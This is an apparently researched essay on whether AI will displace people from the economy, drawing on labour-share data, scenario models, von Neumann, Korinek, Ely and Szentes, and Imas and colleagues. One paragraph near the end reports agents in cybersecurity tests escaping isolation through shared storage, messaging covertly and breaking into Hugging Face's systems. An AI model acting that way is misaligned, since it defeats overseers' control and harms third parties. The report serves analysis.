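In the third quarter of 2026, American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from producing goods and services. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. By another measure, the workers' share was 53% in the second quarter, also a record low, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Economists calculate the share in several ways, so neither figure shows a sudden drop from the 60% many models use as a starting point.

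The labour share would fall if AI were starting to replace workers, but it would also fall if profits rose for any other reason. It can also fall while pay rises. Tabarrok has argued that the decline since the 1990s is a measurement error, because employers increasingly pay in benefits such as health insurance. That shift can't explain the 49.6% figure, which includes benefits.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 19% employment gap among young workers, while an earlier study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped the least experienced and least skilled agents most. Garicano points out that both findings can be true, since AI can make each beginner more productive while companies hire fewer beginners. The gap may mean that AI complements experience, or that it will replace experienced workers later.

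*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, works out how different rates of AI progress would affect the US economy by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI has about as much impact as the internet. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, but companies still do most of that work without it. In the extreme scenario, AI is better than people at most knowledge work, and companies adopt it quickly.

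The table uses GDP and labour shares from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model. Total pay is GDP multiplied by the labour share.

| Scenario for 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | GDP (trillions) | Labour share | Total pay (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | $33.5 | 60% | $20.1 |
| Modest | +1.6% | $34.1 | 59.4% | $20.3 |
| Substantial | +8.3% | $36.3 | 56.1% | $20.4 |
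| Extreme | +32.4% | $44.4 | 45.2% | $20.1 |

Total pay is almost the same in every row. In the extreme scenario, the economy is nearly $11 trillion larger than without AI, and almost all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Knowledge workers earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, and nearly one in five of them is unemployed. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34% higher because AI makes that work more valuable but cannot do it.

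Capital owners do so well partly because companies can't build new capital fast enough by 2030, so existing capital earns more. Korinek and colleagues explain that in standard models, the capital supply catches up in the long run and the gains go to workers, as long as some jobs still need people. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, no jobs need people, and more capital doesn't restore wages.

The model leaves out recessions, political responses, catastrophes and rapid progress in robotics, which could threaten the construction workers' gains. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Some economists who reviewed the work saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Anthropic sells AI, so it has a stake in how people see the technology's economic effects.

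Most people expect something in the lower or middle part of this range. In the project's survey of 10,980 American adults, typical answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario, and about 10% of people gave answers that fit the extreme one. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median person in each group expected AI to become much more capable by 2030, but expected the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year and the share of people in the labour force to shrink slightly, about as much as an ageing population would explain.

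Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the overall labour market so far as "relatively muted". They point out that this is consistent with both a future in which AI changes little and the early stage of one in which it changes nearly everything. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027, so the figures for 2026 aren't yet enough to distinguish them.

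## Which participants a growing economy needs

People could also lose their place in the economy because it no longer needs them at any wage, as American farming stopped needing horses. The boundary of the economy separates the participants and inputs that a growing economy needs to reproduce itself from those it could drop.

Something is inside the boundary of what a growing economy needs if, without it, producers could no longer replace everything they use up and have some left over to expand, even after switching to the best other methods they know. Electricity is inside this boundary, but champagne is outside it because producers could still expand without it.

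An economy can need a group of workers without needing any particular member of it. As of 2026, economies still need human workers in this sense. An economy can lose any one worker and carry on, but if it lost all of them, power stations, mines and chip factories would soon stop, and so would the AI systems that depend on them.

### Goods that make goods

In 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann presented a model at Princeton that showed how fast an economy can grow when it makes its own inputs. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945) describes producers making goods mainly out of other goods, often in circles. For example, coal smelts the iron for the pumps that keep coal mines dry.

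He assumed that doubling all the inputs of a process doubles its output, and that land and labour never run short. He also assumed that people consume only necessities and that all other income goes back into production. The necessities count as an input, so a process that employs ten workers uses up ten workers' food just as it uses up coal. Gloria-Palermo (2010), in *Introducing Formalism in Economics*, remarks that the model's workers are "depicted as draft animals". According to Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, economists of Ricardo's time had already counted necessary wages among the inputs, alongside raw materials and tools.

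Two rules then decide what the economy makes and how.

growth factor × amount of a good used ≤ amount of it made

interest factor × cost of a process's inputs ≥ value of its outputs

Von Neumann's model of a growing economy has two rules. The economy can't use more of any good than it has made, and if there is more of a good than it can use, the price of that good is zero. Competition removes any profit above the going rate of interest from every process, and a process that earns less than that rate shuts down. Von Neumann proved that some set of prices and quantities always satisfies both rules, and that the growth factor and the interest factor are then equal. That growth factor is also the highest that the economy can sustain across all its goods at once, as *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains.

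Suppose a farm turns 100 tonnes of grain into 120 each year. Seed and the workers' food take 70 tonnes, and the horses eat 30. While nobody knows a better method, the economy grows by 20% a year and horse farming earns the going rate. Then someone invents a tractor that does the horses' work for 10 tonnes, which feed the people who make the tractor and its fuel. The farm now turns 80 tonnes into 120, and growth rises to 50%. An investor with 100 tonnes can get 150 back from tractor farming, so nobody will put grain into horse farming, even though it still returns 120.

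The horses are displaced even though horse farming still produces more than it uses, because the same grain would multiply faster in other uses. A machine that did the workers' job for less grain than they eat would displace them in the same way.

Von Neumann's model leaves out everything people want beyond the necessities of life. It therefore shows what an economy could drop if growth were its only aim, but the owners of a real economy may care about other things.

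### Basic goods and luxuries

The economist Piero Sraffa drew a related distinction between basic and non-basic products in *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960). Basic products, as Roncaglia (2009) defines them, are used directly or indirectly to produce everything, while non-basic products are used to produce only some things or nothing. If steel becomes cheaper to make, prices change throughout the economy, whereas a fall in the cost of making champagne changes only its own price and perhaps the prices of a few drinks made with it.

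In 1900, the working horse was basic, meaning that every industry depended on it directly or indirectly. Horses pulled the ploughs that grew grain for workers in every industry, even the drivers of the locomotives. Today, horses are kept mostly for riding, racing or company. Keeping them takes hay, steel and electricity, but hardly any other industry depends on them.

Racehorses are needed to produce more racehorses, but not to produce other goods. Economists call this kind of good a self-reproducing non-basic, and Wright (2005) agrees that racehorses would count as one in *Re: basics vs. non-basics*, a message to an economists' mailing list. People could end up in the same category if they went on raising children and buying food but nothing outside their own part of the economy depended on them. Retired people already live more or less this way, on pensions and savings.

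Sraffa's distinction depends on the methods producers currently use, while the boundary of the economy also depends on the methods they could use. In 1940, most American farms still had draft animals, so horses were still basic. But farmers could already have replaced most of them with tractors as fast as factories could build them. An input can therefore be in use nearly everywhere and still be outside the boundary, or close to it. This means we can't tell how much the economy needs people from how many are at work. Even a few thousand engineers would be inside the boundary if they were the only people who knew how to run chip factories.

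### Two growth rates

Von Neumann also had to assume that every process uses or makes some of every good, however little. Otherwise, he wrote, the economy might "break up into disconnected parts", and it would not need to have a single growth rate. This disconnected case is the interesting one for the future of people alongside AI. According to Gloria-Palermo, other economists later relaxed the assumption.

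Suppose one part of an economy uses people and gets back 1.05 units for every unit it invests, while a machine-only part gets back 1.20. Both parts start at the same size, reinvest everything and share no fixed input.

| Periods | Part that uses people | Machine-only part | Human part's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 21% |
| 25 | 3.4 | 95 | 3.4% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 9,100 | 0.1% |

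After 50 periods, the human part of the economy has grown about 11-fold and the machine-only part about 9,100-fold. People could be far richer than at the start, even though the human part is now only about 0.1% of the total. This is relative displacement without absolute displacement, but absolute displacement could follow if both parts needed the same land or energy.

This would be hard to foresee from the growth of the whole economy. If the machine-only part starts at a thousandth of the size of the human part, it catches up after about 52 periods. After 25 periods, it still makes up less than 3% of the economy, and total growth has risen only from 5% to 5.4%.

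The result changes if the machine-only part needs even a little from people. Suppose people have to check the machines' work, and this keeps the machines' part from growing to more than 100 times the size of the human part. The machines' part reaches that limit after about 35 periods, and from then on both parts grow by 5% per period. This is why von Neumann's tiny amounts were enough to keep all of his economy growing at the same rate. People could also charge a great deal for checking, but the more they could charge, the more the machines' owners would gain by finding a substitute.

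The example assumes that nobody moves their money. Under von Neumann's second rule, anyone free to invest in either part would take their money out of the one that returns 5% a period. The human part would then offer less work, while people who had moved their savings in time would get rich, earning 20% a period.

Nobody knows how fast a machine-only economy could grow. That would depend on how long its robots, mines and factories took to build copies of themselves. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but that figure measures the saving on human wages, which would shrink as robots pushed wages down.

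### People and machines in the same model

Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, instead models both as entities that absorb resources and supply work. The resources maintain them, improve them or increase their numbers, so a person's dinner and a server's electricity have the same economic function. He calls machines and programs that behave this way artificially intelligent agents.

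The number of entities of each kind changes according to a simple rule:

N′ = G(x) N

where N is the number now, N′ is the number in the next period, and x is what each one absorbs. The growth function G turns resources into numbers. If G(x) is 1, the number stays the same, and the x that achieves this is the entity's upkeep. One of the examples in Korinek (2019), *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, is horses and people, who lived in symbiosis for centuries until the tractor arrived.

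In the same slides, Korinek divides American spending in 2018 between people and machines. People absorbed $13.9 trillion through consumption, machines absorbed $3.6 trillion through investment, and $3.5 trillion of government spending was split between them. He thinks this severely understates what machines absorb, because companies book much of it as a running cost. But investment also includes new houses, which are for people.

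#### From rivals to partners

The absorption frontier is the set of combinations of people and machines that an economy could sustain indefinitely. Its shape depends on how productive the machines are.

In the valley from the wage example, the harvest is T^(1/3) N^(2/3) tonnes, there are 27,000 acres, and a person needs one tonne a year. Without machines, the valley can support 27,000 people. The last worker adds two-thirds of a tonne, so each person earns that much in wages and, if everyone owns an equal share of the land, receives another third of a tonne in rent.

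Suppose the valley also has machines that do the same work as a person and run on fuel made from grain. If a machine needs 0.8 tonnes a year, it uses more than the two-thirds of a tonne it adds. The valley can then support two fewer people after adding the first five machines, so machines and people are rivals. If a machine needs only 0.5 tonnes, a sixth of a tonne is left over, and the first two machines allow the valley to support one more person. In Korinek's terms, machines in this valley become symbiotic when the upkeep of each falls below two-thirds of a tonne a year.

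The table shows four points on the frontier when a machine's upkeep is 0.5 tonnes.

| | People | Machines | Harvest (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 27,000 | 0 | 27,000 |
| As many people as possible | 32,000 | 32,000 | 48,000 |
| More machines | 25,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| No people | 0 | 216,000 | 108,000 |

The valley can stay at any of these points, and its harvest is largest at the one with no people. The machines there grow 108,000 tonnes of grain and burn all of it. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible".

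An economy's position on the frontier depends on who controls its resources. In the second row, people receive their own wages and all the rent, and the machines get only their upkeep. Korinek suggests this could mean either that people own the machines or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". The economy could move toward the last row if machines came to own resources, for instance by saving more patiently than people, or if they took resources by force or by outwitting people.

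Better machines widen the gap between the best and worst outcomes for people. If a machine's upkeep fell to 0.25 tonnes, the valley could support about 85,000 people, more than three times as many as without machines, but it could also still support none.

The frontier is a poor guide to how many people there will be, because in this model people multiply until they have just enough to live on, whereas rich countries have low birth rates. The column is better read as the number of people the economy could keep alive.

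#### Three ways for people to survive

Korinek then lets machines become more productive forever. In the long run, both the marginal product of human work and the number of people fall to zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

1. People keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep, as in the second row of the table.
2. The machines have no use for any of the fixed inputs that people need for their own consumption.
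3. Human work is essential for making something that the machines need.

The third condition means that people stay inside the economy's boundary. The first depends on ownership and the second on land and energy, and either could keep people alive outside that boundary. Automation directly removes only the third. People might meet it for a long time if some small but necessary job remained hard to automate, but they would then depend on nobody finding a way to automate it.

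### Machines that favour making machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how people could lose out even if they own everything and can switch the machines off. In its model, companies run machines on a fixed supply of electricity. The machines' output can become new machines or goods for people. Machines last one period, so the economy has to replace them all every period.

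The software in each machine determines how it divides its output between new machines and consumer goods. A machine of type *h* first makes *h* new machines, copying its own software onto each, and then spends the rest of its electricity on consumer goods. The best type for people has *h* = 1, because it replaces itself exactly once and uses the rest to make consumer goods. If a copying error produces a few machines with *h* = 1.01, whether they spread depends on what buyers can see.

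If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can contain the error. The price of the faulty type of machine can fall to zero, so companies earn nothing by making more. They then give these machines less electricity, and the machines don't multiply.

If buyers can't tell the types apart, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. The faulty machines leave 1.01 copies for every one that the good machines leave, so after enough generations they replace the good ones. Types that make still more copies then displace the faulty machines. The process stops only when there are so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself.

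Suppose, for example, that output depends on the number of machines as follows.

| | Machines | Total output | Used to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for people | 1 million | 2 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Stable outcome | 3 million | 3 million | 3 million | 0 |

Total output is 50% higher in the second row, but people get none of it.

#### When buyers can see a little

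The most realistic case is in between, where buyers see with some error how many copies a machine has made and can refuse machines whose figures look wrong. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable outcome is still the one in which people get nothing, however small the errors are.

Suppose the measurement can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the chance of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. A good machine, which makes one copy, then reads between 0.9 and 1.1, so a reading above 1.1 reveals a cheat. A machine that makes 1.05 copies reads above 1.1 about 12.5% of the time. If buyers scrap the copies whenever this happens, an average of only 0.92 copies survive and the type dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies reads above 1.1 only 0.5% of the time. An average of 1.005 of its copies survive, so machines that cheat this slightly gradually take over.

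The calculation depends on how likely errors of different sizes are. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time. Only about 0.96 copies would survive, so the type would die out. The proof relies on the assumption that the chance of an error falls smoothly to zero at the limit. This is plausible for many measurements, but it might not hold for a strict enough audit.

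The model also lets people respond only through prices. They own the electricity, and would presumably pass a law, cut off the power or demand new software long before their consumption reached zero. No company in the model can do this because each acts alone. The result is a good argument against relying on the market to keep machines useful to people. It is much weaker as a forecast, partly because today's AI systems don't copy themselves into their successors; companies train new systems to replace them.

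### Breeding or natural selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a broader version of this last point in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued that natural selection will give AI systems the drives of evolved animals, such as self-preservation and the urge to gather resources. Boudry and Friederich answer that AI development looks more like domestication. Breeders plan which animals reproduce and can choose docile ones. Developers can likewise choose obedient AI systems, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish ones.

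In 2026 Boudry returned to the subject in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, which discusses a new paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The three distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. Boudry thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than they suggest. But he and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they began to reproduce and compete without supervision.

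The comparison with domestication fairly describes AI in 2026, when companies decide which systems to copy. It doesn't fully answer Ely and Szentes, though, because breeders can select only for what they can measure. The buyers Ely and Szentes describe also try to choose good machines, and they fail only because they can't see small differences.

Domestication did not protect horses from displacement. Breeders select for what is useful to them, and a company may likewise want an AI system because it is good at designing chips or building data centres. Its customers may be other companies that want the same thing. Even if every system involved were perfectly obedient, the machine-only part of the economy would still grow faster than the rest.

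### Does an economy need human buyers?

Perhaps the most common objection to a machine-only economy is that businesses need customers. If people have no income, nobody will buy what the machines make, and production will stop.

In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, which raises its profits. An automated fund buys the company, which eventually stops selling batteries for family cars and sells them for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy in this scenario keeps growing even though no person wants anything it makes.

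In Alexander's simplest version, one company uses mining robots to produce steel, and another uses steel to produce mining robots. Suppose 100 robots can mine 1,200 tonnes of steel in a year before they wear out, and each robot takes 10 tonnes to make. The second company turns the steel into 120 robots, which mine 1,440 tonnes the next year. Each company is the other's only customer, and both grow by 20% a year.

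Alexander doubts that such a loop would arise except by accident. He reasons that the first companies sold to people, and the next ones sold to companies that sold to people, so every company should trace back to something a person wants. He also suggests that people would ultimately own all the shares, though he asks "is this right?" He worries that a long enough chain of companies could lose its connection to what people want. His example is a plan to build floating platforms midway between New York and London so that traders can profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, which serves no obvious human need.

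#### Consumption and investment

Demand comes from companies as well as people, because companies buy investment goods in order to produce more. When a mining company buys a robot, the robot's maker gets paid whether or not anyone consumes what the robot helps produce. The objection leaves out this demand. Korinek calls it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods".

HET Website's *Von Neumann System* describes three sources of demand in the economist Michio Morishima's 1960 extension of von Neumann's model: industry, which buys inputs for the next round of production; capitalists, who spend part of their profits; and workers, who spend their wages. If there are no workers and capitalists reinvest all their profits, industry buys the whole output and the economy grows as fast as it can.

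Horses were once an enormous market for hay. When that demand fell, farmers used the land for other crops, and the economy kept growing.

The harder part of Alexander's doubt is why anyone would pay for growth that nobody enjoys. One answer is that only some owners need to prefer reinvesting. Suppose two owners each earn 20% a year on their wealth. One spends half of her profits and reinvests the rest, while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the first has 117 times her starting wealth and the second has 9,100 times hers. If they started equal, the first now owns 1.3% of their combined wealth, so nearly all demand comes from the second, who buys nothing for herself. Companies competing for market share, governments competing for military power, and AI systems told to maximise a fund's value could all behave like the second owner.

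Murphy (2016), in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, objects instead that robots need ore to make steel, so they can't multiply without people's approval as long as people own the ore. One of his readers replied that the robots could simply buy the ore if they were good enough at providing what its owners wanted. Murphy is right that ownership would give people a say and an income, but they would give up both if they sold their land. Whether they would keep it depends on property and politics.

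The objection about buyers is stronger over a few years than in the long run. Most spending in America is still consumer spending, and few factories could quickly switch from making sofas to making robot parts. If wages fell quickly, shops and restaurants would lose customers, and their suppliers would cancel investments. The slump could slow automation for a while, because falling sales discourage investment of every kind, including in automation. It would do less to discourage investment by a chip maker whose customers were already other machine builders.

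## Whether AI systems would trade mainly with one another

Even if machines could run an economy without people, AI systems might keep trading with people because it benefits them. Whether they would depends on how much each side gains from a deal and what it takes to arrange one.

### An economy as a network

An economy can be pictured as a network of participants linked by trade. A company or a country is a cluster of participants with many links inside it and fewer to the outside. If nearly all the valuable links ran from person to person or from AI to AI, people and AIs would form two parallel economies, even if they used the same money.

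Numbers alone can make AI systems trade mostly with one another. Suppose everyone can trade with everyone else, and nobody prefers their own kind.

| Possible links | 100 people and 100 AI systems | 100 people and 10,000 AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Person to AI | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AI to AI | 4,950 | 49,995,000 |
| Share involving a person | 75% | 2% |

In the second economy, people are involved in only 2% of the links, but each person has 10,099 possible partners instead of 199. People are displaced in relative terms, but they lose in absolute terms only if trading with them stops being worthwhile.

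Larger markets allow more specialisation, which gives people and AI systems a reason to stay in one market. A heart surgeon, for example, needs more patients than a village can provide. But the smaller group gains more from the combined market. If the 100 people join a market of 10,000 similar AI systems, the AI systems' market grows by 1% and the people's market grows about a hundredfold. In 2026 the imbalance is reversed, because people and their companies do nearly all the buying.

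AI systems could end up trading mainly with one another if deals with people cost more to arrange. Suppose an AI system spends one cent arranging a deal with another AI system and $5 arranging one with a person, who needs an explanation and may take a day to reply. A deal worth $3 is then worth making only with another AI system. A deal worth $50 is worth making with either, but a person offering the same service would have to charge $4.99 less to compete. Small, frequent deals would therefore be the first that AI systems make only with one another.

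AI systems might also find it easier to trust one another. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code before making a deal. In theory, this lets two programs cooperate even if they meet only once and each could gain by cheating. But Hadfield and Koh stress that the goals of today's AI systems are opaque even to their developers, so reading the code may not reveal much.

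AI can also reduce the time and effort it takes to deal with people. An assistant that knows what its user wants could compare prices and haggle for her at machine speed. The deal would be between two AI systems, but she would get the goods. AI systems could therefore trade almost entirely with one another while still working for people.

How well an AI assistant can act for its user depends on how well it knows that user. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI stand-ins search an unlimited population for people's matches. When many traits matter, small errors in how the stand-ins represent people add up, until a person would do better by meeting just two candidates herself.

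### Growth in many places or in one

An older dispute is about whether AI would grow through trade at all. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), the economist Robin Hanson argued that futurists expect too much self-sufficiency from new technologies such as space colonies, desktop factories and AI. The world economy had been doubling about every fifteen years, and he thought this was because each region could use advances made in all the others. For instance, improving chips keeps getting harder, but a richer world can spend more on it. He expected that a small group that cut itself off would fall behind.

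Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, which were later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it far surpasses everyone else.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, so a single team can't get ahead of everyone else with a few brilliant ones.

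Yudkowsky (2008), in *Total Nano Domination*, replied that Engelbart depended on outside companies for his chips and electricity, so his team could not improve either. Suppose making a computer takes ten equally expensive steps, and a group learns to halve the cost of every step it controls. Controlling one step makes the computer 5% cheaper, while controlling all ten halves its cost, and the group can use the savings to look for the next improvement. So the more a group does for itself, the faster it can pull ahead. Yudkowsky granted that self-sufficiency comes by degrees. A factory might make 99% of its own parts and still have to buy the last chip, which gives rivals time to catch up.

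He expected AI systems to find it hard to trade improvements, and each system's gains to stay within that system, because systems with different designs would store what they had learned in incompatible ways.

By 2026, each side has been right about something. AI has grown through worldwide trade, as Hanson expected. Its supply chain includes memory from Korea, chip factories in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Different companies' systems can also exchange text and code, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes new shared standards for agents to work together. But today's leading models are generalists, which fits Yudkowsky's doubt that AI could match people at one demanding job without being able to learn many others.

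Yudkowsky argued that even if many AI systems did trade improvements freely, people couldn't install them in their own brains and would be "like a country that no one can invest in". Like Newman, he expected that explaining work to people would often take AI systems more effort than the work was worth.

People can benefit from better tools without upgrading their brains, and most gains from technology so far have reached them that way. But Hanson's argument is about the value of many trading partners, and it applies whether or not those partners are human.

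### What limits the size of a company

If doing more in-house speeds up growth, why doesn't one giant company do everything? The economist Ronald Coase raised this question in 1937. A common answer is that larger organisations divide work more finely, but their members must spend more effort keeping track of one another.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses this idea to model how AI could change companies. It defines competence as how much workers produce in a company of a given size, and coordination as how well their productivity holds up as the company grows.

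In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers score 1 and 9. A company needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores, which is close to the lower one when they are far apart:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. An equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. It means a team of people can outperform an AI system that is better than each of them working alone.

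Coordination sets the best size for a company:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

| Coordination | Best size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

At a coordination of 1 or more, each added worker makes the others more productive, however large the company already is. People stay below this level because their attention is limited, much of what they know is hard to pass on, and they have their own careers to think about. Copies of one AI model might reach it, since they could share everything they know and work toward the same goal.

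The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are poor at coding and writing but score 0.97 at coordination. A company can also run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each.

| AI available | Coders' and writers' pay | Coordinators' pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| As good as the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, but no better at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

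In the second row, all fourteen people still have jobs, and their teams still produce more per worker than AI teams do. Their pay falls because companies add AI copies until the product's price drops to an AI team's cost of making it. In the third row, coordinators earn more than coders and writers because they make increasingly capable AI copies more productive.

Nobody quits at these wages because people in the model get only 0.25 if they don't work. The model has no cost of living, so "employed" doesn't mean that people can live on their pay. If they needed 1 to live, everyone in the second row would be comfortable, but nobody in the third row would be.

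If AI coordination passes 1, a single giant AI company takes over the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs because AI no longer needs their help. Coders and writers keep working in a niche market that is too small for the giant to benefit from its size, even when AI is better at everything. However, Imas and colleagues limit this result to AI that has only just reached that level.

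The model explains who works with whom, but it takes the buyers as given, so it doesn't show whether AI companies would sell mainly to people or to one another.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

To study how people lose jobs, Imas and colleagues raise what people can get elsewhere from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. They then improve AI in two ways.

In the first case, AI coordinates almost as well as the human coordinators and slowly gets better at coding and writing. A company that employs both people and AI gradually reduces its human coders and writers from about 4.6 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker).

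In the second case, AI scores 4 at both tasks and gets better at coordination. A person in a human company produces 13.8 units. In the model, a copy in an AI company produces 12.2 units when its coordination is 0.80 and 14.1 when it is 0.86. People and copies both cost 1, so the human companies become uncompetitive when AI coordination reaches about 0.85, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once. At that point, AI is still less competent than the human teams (4 against 5) and its coordination is well below 1, but AI companies outcompete human ones because their copies can work in somewhat larger teams.

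The drop is so sudden partly because the human companies are all alike. Real companies differ, so AI would overtake them at different times. The drop also depends on people's alternatives. If they had only 0.25 to fall back on, they would have accepted lower pay and kept working. The same improvement in AI can therefore eliminate jobs where people have good alternatives and reduce wages where they don't.

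Gradual losses are not necessarily easier to deal with. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Imas gave the example of telephone operators. Machines took over their work between about 1920 and 1940, and many operators ended up in jobs that paid less. Imas thinks a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would bring a fast political response, as the pandemic did, while a slow movement of workers into worse jobs might not.

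### How well AI teams coordinate

Imas and colleagues argue that poor coordination helps explain why AI has changed the economy so little despite its abilities. They cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because the agents misunderstood one another, lost information when handing over work or didn't check results properly. In another 2025 study, adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%.

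These figures may be out of date, because agents have since become much better at working alone, as their higher scores on the Remote Labor Index show. Some of the failures may therefore have been due more to the agents' limited individual ability than to poor teamwork.

The paper's more recent evidence still suggests that coordination is lagging. OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, but in September 2026 its researcher Noam Brown said that agents trained to work together easily fall into working separately. He attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to teamwork and the rest to single agents working for a long time. If he is right, AI is improving faster at tasks than at coordination. In the model, that lowers wages before it produces giant AI companies.

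An incident in July 2026 offers evidence both for and against AI agents' ability to coordinate. During cybersecurity tests, roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared storage area and used it as a message board, exchanging some 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination, because the agents had false beliefs about how they were being graded and neglected their assigned tasks. But hundreds of agents organised a joint operation that nobody had asked for. Companies may find it easier to get agents to cooperate than to make sure they cooperate on the right task.

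If AI teams learn to work well together, it may become hard to include people. Patel expects companies to design production around AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI who was also on the podcast, thinks this is plausible and adds that a person doing the last tenth of a job could make the whole job slower or worse.

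Suppose a product worth $1,000 takes ten steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. If AI gets each step right 99.9% of the time, 99% of the products are good. If a person does one of the steps and gets it right 95% of the time, only about 94% are good. Even if she worked for free, she would have to save the company around $49 per product to be worth including. For now, people often keep their jobs for the same reason, because AI is less reliable than they are.

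### Work that people want from people

Customers can value a café more because a person serves the coffee. Imas calls such work relational, and thinks it could include much more than performances. For example, a machine could do a doctor's paperwork and phone calls, while patients paid extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. Like Brynjolfsson and McAfee, he sees this demand for human service as the key difference between people and horses.

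In *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that demand for human labour would fall to zero only if no spending paid for human work at any point in the supply chain. Making a cup of coffee, for example, would have to involve no human workers, not even to build the delivery truck, and the same would apply to every other product.

Albrecht then supposes that AI does all the work in 85% of the economy. The other 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, surgery and live performance, and at least 30% of that pays for human work. The labour share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%.

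Albrecht makes clear that these numbers are assumptions, and a labour share of 4.5% would be a huge fall. If the share is 60% today, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep total pay the same. Showing that the share would stay above zero also does little to rule out displacement, since the same is true of working horses, which some people still pay for carriage rides.

Albrecht's evidence on spending is more persuasive. As goods became cheaper, Americans shifted their spending towards services, which now make up about two-thirds of consumer spending and pay a larger share of their income to workers than goods producers do. One study he cites attributes more than 75% of shifts like this to people getting richer, and the rest to changing prices. Software hasn't pushed workers out of the industries that use it most either. Labour receives 67% of the value added there, compared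 with 55% in the industries that use it least.

But customers bought these services when only people could provide them. Trammell points out that nothing has yet been automated across its whole supply chain. Even for computers and electronics, only about half of the value goes to capital, and the rest goes to workers. He expects AI to change this for at least some goods. We can't infer from past spending how often customers will choose a person when a machine offers the same service for much less.

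Imas and his colleagues tested this more directly in an experiment by asking people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print. When there was only one copy, people would pay much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they would pay far less for the human-made print but about the same for the AI print. Imas thinks buyers of the single print felt a connection with the artist.

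This is encouraging for people whose work is personal, such as portrait painters and therapists, but less so for people who make goods in bulk, because the premium shrank as the number of copies grew. Imas also says that economists lack data on how much people would pay for a human in most jobs.

#### New things to buy

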